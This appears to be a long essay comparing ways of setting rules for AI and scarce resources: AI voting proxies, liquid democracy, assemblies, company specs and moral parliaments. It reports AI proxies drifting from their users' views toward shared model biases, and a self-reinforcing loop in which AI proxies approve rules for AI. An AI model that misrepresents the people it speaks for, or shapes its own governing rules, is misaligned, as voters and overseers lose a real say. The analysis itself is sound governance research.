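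A human trustee may be just as opinionated as a language model. But the nurse can choose between a doctor who prioritises age and one who prioritises survival, while several language models may share the same bias.

Habermolt shows signs of a similar drift in proxies that are only meant to speak for their users. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 means the same. Opinions that proxies wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the proxy had first interviewed its user about the topic. Proxies with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who complete an interview may differ from the rest, but the shared opening is more likely to come from the model than from the users.

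Debate may make AI proxies represent voters less accurately. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's leanings as they argued.

### Many proxies, one model

Drift is most dangerous when it affects many ballots in the same way. Suppose 540 of 1,000 stakeholders favour A and 460 favour B. If their proxies misread one in ten voters on each side, A still wins by 532 to 468. If the proxies misread one in ten of A's supporters and none of B's, B wins by 514 to 486. A larger electorate would not correct this, just as it does not correct other shared errors. For example, 101 proxies that always gave the same answer would be no more accurate than one.

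*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gives a clear example of agents making the same choice, though not in a vote. Nine AI agents each had a job to finish on one of two servers, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. All nine saw a record showing that the larger server was working again. In all 24 trials that used Claude Haiku 5.5 and included a description of how the server might recover, every agent chose the larger server, so six jobs finished instead of eight. Any one agent could have guaranteed that its job finished by switching to the smaller server. With two other models, giving each agent a different number, without instructions for using it, spread out their choices and increased the number of finished jobs. This remedy is less suitable for proxy voting, because a random number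 can make proxies disagree without making any of them represent its user more faithfully.

The company behind the model also gains power that a vote count doesn't show. If five of the nine ventilator voters used proxies from one company, that company could decide every result by changing the model. Limits on voting weight, which restrain popular human proxies, would not prevent this because each AI proxy would hold only one vote. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) points out that models of mixed human and AI societies typically treat artificial agents as independent, though they may act together for the companies that own them.

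Using several companies' models would guard against interference by any one company, but it may not produce more varied opinions. On Habermolt, proxies that users ran on outside software, presumably with a wider range of models, were as alike as the website's own, with a similarity of 0.747.

### AI systems voting on rules for AI

Shared leanings among proxies pose a circular danger when the proxies decide how to govern AI, because AI systems are then writing the rules for AI systems. In the first part of their study, Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 deliberations in which AI proxies drafted rules for swarms, large groups of AI agents that work together. Language models played the citizens, interviewed them, argued for them, wrote the rules and judged whether the citizens would be satisfied.

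The rules did not obviously favour AI. In 916 of the 1,000 policies, humans had to approve some kinds of action before a swarm could take them, while 35 of the policies protected agents from being penalised for reporting problems. But this test could not have detected a bias in favour of AI, because no human judged the results. Agreement was also suspiciously easy, as every debate ended at the earliest possible round. The simulated citizens found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, and in 69% of policies from groups in which they had no proxy.

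Existing restrictions on the models can also limit what the proxies discuss. Anthis and colleagues started 6,000 budget deliberations but had to drop 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. One question on that topic was how tightly to restrict AI's use in such research, so the developers' current policy prevented some debates about what that policy should be.

If developers trained new models on rules that proxies had approved, the next generation of proxies would probably approve similar rules, and each round of approval would look like new public consent. People could break this loop by voting directly on rules for AI, or by voting directly in a random sample of cases and comparing the results with their proxies' votes.

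### Confirmation and absent voters

The most direct safeguard is for the voter to confirm each ballot before it counts. In their shareholder proposal, Fulay and colleagues also call for strong oversight and for telling people what their proxy has done, partly because they fear investors would otherwise stop paying attention.

Optional checking does not seem to be enough. Habermolt users can correct anything their proxy has written, but Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 people whose proxies ran on the website had ever revised an opinion. Corrections also apply only to future debates, so someone whose proxy has misrepresented them in twenty debates has to fix twenty opinions by hand. Compulsory confirmation would prevent this, but voters who did not respond would lose their votes, and many of them appointed a proxy because they had no time to respond. In the ventilator example,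 the nurse could approve a standing ranking of the rules in advance, and the hospital could ask for her approval again whenever her proxy proposed a change.

Another safeguard is to use AI proxies only for people who would otherwise not vote. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 elections, using data from American presidential elections and the budget vote in Aarau. Language models' ballots matched the real ones 84.5% of the time when there were two candidates, but only 28% of the time in a survey on the Aarau projects and under 6% in the actual vote, which had many more options. A simpler statistical model did slightly better.

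AI proxies reproduced the collective results much more accurately than the individual ballots, especially under proportional rules. One such rule, the method of equal shares, gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they voted for. Under the proportional rules, the projects that won with AI ballots matched the real result about 70% of the time, well above the figure for funding the most popular projects. AI proxies also did more good when they replaced people likely to abstain than when they replaced voters at random. That favours using them for absent voters, but Majumdar and colleagues counted people who distrust institutions among those likely to abstain. People who abstain out of distrust may not want a machine to vote in their name, so a hospital would need their consent first.

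AI could also help voters choose human proxies. In *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation*, Droll, Kaushik and Messias propose software that infers possible proxies' values from their past votes and public posts, then recommends those who share the voter's values. It would also warn the voter if a proxy departs from those values or stops voting. Nobody has yet tested it in practice. Biased recommendations could still steer many voters towards the same people, but voters could question the person casting their vote.

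## Comparison with other ways of deciding together

Hospitals rationed scarce machines long before anyone proposed voting on the rules, and several kinds of institution already make such decisions. These institutions differ from a vote among stakeholders mainly in who takes part and in what people who object can do about the result.

### Committees, lawmakers, juries and owners

In the early 1960s, an artificial kidney centre in Seattle could treat only a few of the patients who would die without dialysis. Doctors ruled out patients the treatment was unlikely to help. An anonymous committee of seven, including a banker, a minister, a housewife and a surgeon, chose among the rest. The journalist Shana Alexander reported in *Life* magazine in 1962 that members considered factors such as income, education and number of dependants. Critics complained that the committee favoured people like its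 members.

Hospitals appoint their ethics committees, which now consist mostly of doctors, nurses, ethicists, lawyers and a few lay people. The members usually discuss a case until they agree, and often they only advise the treating doctor. A patient who objects may get a second review or go to court. Such a committee knows the medical facts and can meet within a day or two. It is less clear that its members are better judges of right and wrong, since the order in which dilemmas are presented affects even professional philosophers' judgments.

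An elected legislature can change the options as well as choose among them. The US Congress ended most rationing of dialysis in 1972 by extending Medicare, a public health insurance programme, to nearly everyone with kidney failure. The Seattle committee had no power to do that, and neither would the nine ventilator voters. Legislators decide by majority, and people can challenge a law at the next election or, where a constitution protects their rights, in court. But legislating is slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024.

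Regulators fill in the details of laws. American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, consider comments and give reasons, and a court can strike down a rule it finds arbitrary. Courts can also intervene for one person. In 2013 the parents of a ten-year-old girl challenged a rule that gave children under 12 lower priority for adult lungs, and a federal judge ordered that she be allowed to compete with the adults. This kind of remedy favours families who can find a lawyer quickly, but a stakeholder vote has no equivalent unless someone adds an appeal procedure.

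Lawmakers and regulators are also open to pressure. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared the outcomes of 1,779 American policy questions with what different groups wanted. Business groups and the rich had substantial influence, while average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics reply that average and rich citizens want the same thing on most questions, so average citizens often get their way. Public comments do little to offset the pressure. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fake. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) add that commenters seldom engage with one another and that agencies struggle to find anything useful among the duplicates.

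Juries and citizens' assemblies are chosen by lot. An American criminal jury, usually of twelve, must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime, and it gives no reasons for its verdict. A convicted defendant can appeal, but prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal. Members of a citizens' assembly hear experts and campaigners, talk in small groups and vote on recommendations. Enríquez and colleagues put the typical size at 50 to 200 people. Ireland's assembly had 99 citizens and a chair, and in 2017 it voted by 64% to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. Opponents then had two more chances to defeat the proposal, first in parliament and then in a referendum, in which 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

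An assembly chosen by lot reliably includes members of large groups but can miss small ones. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a simple random assembly of 100 people has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of its members. Organisers can reserve seats, but they must then decide which groups matter. Assemblies are also expensive. France's climate convention brought together 150 people over nine months and cost more than €5 million.

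Shareholders usually have one vote per share, and many let a fund manager vote for them. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst (2019) estimated that three fund companies cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies. Some founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns roughly an eighth of Meta but controls about 60% of its votes. Shareholders who lose a vote can sell their shares or, in some cases, sue the directors, and most American shareholder resolutions on social questions are only advisory. People affected by a company's decisions, such as patients, have no vote unless they own shares. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) respond to the argument that companies benefit society most by serving their shareholders. They say this works only if companies bear the costs they impose on others, which generally takes government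 action.

Finally, an AI company can write the rules itself. OpenAI, for example, publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Outsiders can send feedback or use another company's product, but they have no formal way to appeal. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI may be a weak check, because nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical advocacy page.

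The table compares these procedures with the three kinds of vote among stakeholders. A dagger (†) marks a judgement based on argument rather than data or a documented case.

| Procedure | Who is included | Knowledge | Protection of minorities | Accountability | Resistance to capture | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct vote | People with a ballot and time to use it | Uneven; shared errors remain | Weak under plurality, better under proportional rules | Voters answer to nobody† | Exposed to fake voters and to whoever writes the ballot | Days or weeks; cheap online† |
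| Liquid democracy | Also people without time, though few delegated in Friesland | Can improve, but people delegated too often in experiments | Much as in a direct vote† | Voters can recall proxies, but long chains blur responsibility† | Weak when a few proxies hold many votes | Immediate with standing ballots; cheap† |
| Modelled votes | Only people who supply models, 23 at the food charity | Limited to the features that designers list | Averaging can shrink a minority's share | Voters rarely see their ballots† | Designers choose the features and the way to merge models† | Immediate once built; a year's work at the food charity |
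| Legislature or regulator | Adult citizens, indirectly | Staff, hearings and comments† | Courts can enforce rights | Elections and courts | Lobbying matters, though how much is disputed | Often years; expensive† |
| Ethics committee | A few appointees | Good on medical facts; moral expertise unproven | Depends on the members, as in Seattle | Weak if members are anonymous† | Depends on who appoints them† | Days; cheap† |
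| Citizens' assembly or jury | A random sample | Grows during discussion | Small groups may have no member | Members never face re-election† | Hard to lobby in advance, but organisers choose the speakers† | Months and sometimes millions for an assembly |
| Shareholder vote | Owners, in proportion to shares | Often left to fund managers | None for people without shares | Directors answer to owners† | Large owners dominate | Usually once a year; cheap† |
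| Company's own rules | Employees | Good on the technology† | At the company's discretion | Publicity, regulators and lost customers† | Exposed to commercial pressure† | Fast and cheap† |

The daggers are most common under accountability and cost, where a hospital would have to rely on its own judgement. The procedures can also be combined. For example, a regulator could rule out some alternatives, a citizens' assembly could draft the rest, stakeholders could vote on them, and an ethics committee could hear appeals from individual patients. Each added procedure gives people another chance to object but takes more time.

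### How much AI companies have let the public decide

A company can consult thousands of people and still ignore them. Ovadya and colleagues therefore grade public involvement by how much power an organisation gives up. Their Democracy Levels framework starts from a "unilateral authority", which can decide alone, and asks which parts of a decision it has handed to a democratic process. Such a process must treat participants as equals at some essential stage. The hospital's board could stand at any of six levels:

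| Level | What the democratic process does | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The board writes the ventilator rule |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Stakeholders vote, and the board considers the result |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision, which the authority can change or veto only on terms set beforehand | The winning rule takes effect unless it fails a safety test that the board published before the vote |
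| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The system must apply the winning rule if that is feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically under set conditions and is binding | Every major software update triggers a new binding vote |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes | Stakeholder bodies control the ballot, the voting rule and the timetable |

The step from L1 to L2 matters more than it may appear to, because the board can no longer find a reason to reject the result after seeing it and has to state its possible reasons in advance.

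In an early exercise in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals through Polis, a website that groups participants by how they vote. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the popular principles slightly and trained a research model on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model was less biased on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on other tasks. This shows that a company can train a model on public principles without an obvious loss of quality, though lower bias is only one thing participants might have wanted.

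The vote did not bind Anthropic. Ovadya and colleagues report that the company used one of the public's clauses in training a model it released, and they place the exercise at L1. They think it could have reached L2 if criteria for accepting or rejecting the principles had been set in advance.

OpenAI first funded outside teams to try methods such as video discussions and public audits of models. For a later project, *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each reviewed between five and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings. Participants did not read OpenAI's Model Spec, but a language model ranked the same answers according to it.

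The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political material, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement may be inflated because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which may have skewed its interpretation of the Spec toward what people would like. The figure is also an average, so a minority of people could disagree with the model nearly every time.

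Researchers and software then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, and nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. The company also said it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, which users cannot override, so the public had the least influence over those rules. This process was also L1 by the framework's definitions.

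OpenAI has since improved how it records people's reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) expresses participants' values as explicit scoring criteria, so readers can see which answer a crowd preferred and why. A reviewer who rejects the crowd's choice can then respond to its reasons. The criteria also predicted rankings that were not used to produce them.

OpenAI kept control of its Model Spec in the revision of 29 October 2026, which organises the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document, sets the boundaries within which developers and users may direct a model, and will keep learning from research, use and feedback. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the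 Spec is still the only source of instructions at the highest level. He also objects that OpenAI treated "love humanity" as a matter of style when it cut back the guidance on that subject. Whether he is right is a question of value that the company's staff decided.

Meta's community forums give participants more time to think. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots. Participants answered a questionnaire, read briefing material, talked online in small groups, questioned experts and answered the questionnaire again. Most accepted human-like chatbots as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. The results inform Meta's policies and products but do not bind the company, so Ovadya and colleagues also place the forums at L1.

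Meta has given up more power elsewhere. Its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, makes binding decisions on whether individual posts stay on the company's platforms. Ovadya and colleagues rate this power at L4, but they stress that the board was not designed to represent the public and that its advice on general policy is only L1. When Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, the board could not stop the change, though it later criticised the company for making it hastily. If a hospital let stakeholders decide individual cases while its own board kept control of the rules, the stakeholders would likewise be unable to stop a change to those rules.

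A high level therefore does not mean that a process is good. Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately, asking for instance whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process resists manipulation, and whether outsiders can check it. Binding an organisation to a careless or rigged vote could be worse than letting it decide alone. They think the case for handing over power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who cannot easily avoid it and the stakes are high enough to justify the effort. The ventilator rule meets all of these conditions, while a chatbot's tone, which each user can adjust, meets hardly any.

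Some reformers would take the choice of questions away from the companies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a worldwide citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI laboratories, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Independence would make the assembly harder for governments and companies to control, but nobody would have to follow its decisions until a government or company agreed to. On the framework's scale, those decisions would start at L1 like the rest.

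### Voting against deliberation

Meta's participants talked before they answered, while OpenAI's ranked the answers alone. Enríquez and colleagues think this difference matters more than who casts the vote. In their view, liquid democracy addresses "who decides but not how they deliberate". They cite research in which people in organised discussions learned facts, noticed concerns they had overlooked and became more willing to accept results they disliked. A nurse who delegates her vote to a doctor may have it cast by someone better informed without learning anything herself.

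They also cite experiments by Mooers and colleagues in which delegation did poorly. Those experiments used tasks with right answers, which don't test what happens when a nurse and her proxy discuss a question of value first, so they support the argument less than suggested. Ford's version of delegation already includes some deliberation, though only for the proxies, who join the debate and may change their minds.

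Social choice theorists reply that discussion rarely ends in complete agreement. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a decision has to combine conflicting preferences somehow, and that this usually happens implicitly or not at all. If the hospital's stakeholders talk all afternoon and never vote, whoever writes the summary decides what they concluded. Having software write the summary does not remove this power. Enríquez and colleagues themselves cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues that language models' summaries underrepresent minority views and vary with the order of the contributions. Voting can also be unfair, but the losing side can check the count.

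Institutions known for discussion also count votes. Ireland's assembly ended with ballots. Juries often vote early, and Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found in *The American Jury* (1966) that the side with a majority on the first ballot won in about nine cases out of ten. Discussion therefore seldom reverses a jury's first majority, although it may have shaped opinions before that ballot.

Discussion can still make voting work better. In the earlier example, three stakeholders rank the ventilator rules A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, which produces a cycle. If discussion leads them to see the choice as running from saving the most lives (A) to giving everyone the same chance (C), with B in between, the third stakeholder may still want C most but now prefer B to A. B then beats both A and C by two votes to one, so the cycle disappears even though nobody has changed their first choice.

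Christian List and colleagues found some evidence of this effect in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). After organised discussions, more participants' rankings fitted a common line of this kind, particularly on subjects that had received little public attention. Rules for AI systems may often be such subjects, though abortion and other long-standing disputes probably are not. Even when people agree on what the line is, they may still stand at opposite ends of it.

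Discussion can also drive people apart. In a 2007 study, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of a liberal city and a conservative one in Colorado discuss political questions with others from their own city. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Mixed groups with trained moderators should be less prone to this, which is a reason to choose participants by lot instead of inviting volunteers who already agree.

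The two sides partly agree. Bachmann and colleagues accept that people affected by AI will usually need discussion to form a view, because few are experts. Enríquez and colleagues describe their subject as the reasoning that comes before any vote. The two sides still disagree about where to spend limited time and money. Enríquez and colleagues propose using AI to prompt people to reflect, summarise contributions and keep discussion civil, at little extra cost per person, while leaving every judgement to the participants. They would not allow AI proxies to debate for their users.

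In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman argues that AI will make referendums cheaper and more frequent by drafting proposals and finding supporters, but warns that it will also flood the debate with AI-generated material. A hospital could guard against this by requiring some weeks of discussion before a new rule takes effect, much as Shubik wanted every referendum held twice.

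### A parliament of ethical theories

A moral parliament gives votes to ethical theories, whereas all these procedures give them to people or their representatives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2009 for a single decision-maker who is unsure which theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable the decision-maker thinks it is, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do.

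Suppose a hospital ethicist gives probability 4/9 to a theory that ranks the ventilator rules A > B > C, 3/9 to one that ranks them C > B > A, and 2/9 to one that ranks them B > C > A. With nine seats, the parliament has the same ballots as the nine stakeholders. Plurality again picks A and Borda picks B, so replacing people with theories has not removed the need to choose a voting rule. In *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016), William MacAskill argues for Borda when theories only rank the options.

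Bargaining offers another way to reach a compromise. In Bostrom's proposal, delegates act as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Say that every delegate values their favourite rule at 1, their second choice at *u* and their last choice at 0. If all vote for their favourites, A's delegates expect

4/9 + (2/9)*u*,

because A has four chances in nine and B has two. They do better with a guaranteed B if *u* is greater than this, which means greater than 4/7. C's delegates accept B if *u* is greater than 3/7. So whenever *u* exceeds 4/7, every delegate gains from agreeing on B. The lottery never takes place, since the decision-maker simply adopts the option with the most votes. Its purpose is to give small theories something to bargain with, so that a theory with 51% of the seats cannot ignore the rest.

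The parliament also limits the influence of theories that assign enormous stakes, because each theory has a fixed number of seats. If the ethicist averaged the theories' scores, a theory that valued each life a million times more than its rivals did could outweigh all the others, much as the voter with the largest weights dominated the averaged model.

A moral parliament cannot provide anyone's consent. A theory has no interests and is not harmed by losing a vote, so the argument that everyone affected deserves an equal say does not apply to it. Someone also has to decide how probable each theory is. If the ethicist does this, the parliament is an orderly way for one expert to decide alone. If the hospital averages its stakeholders' answers, the stakeholders are still voting, but on theories instead of alternatives.

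The hospital could combine the two designs by giving a theory one ballot alongside those of the nine stakeholders, much like the "dummy" agent that Greene and colleagues suggested. If that ballot ranked the lottery first, A and C would tie under plurality with four votes each, and whoever had chosen the theory would have prevented A from winning.
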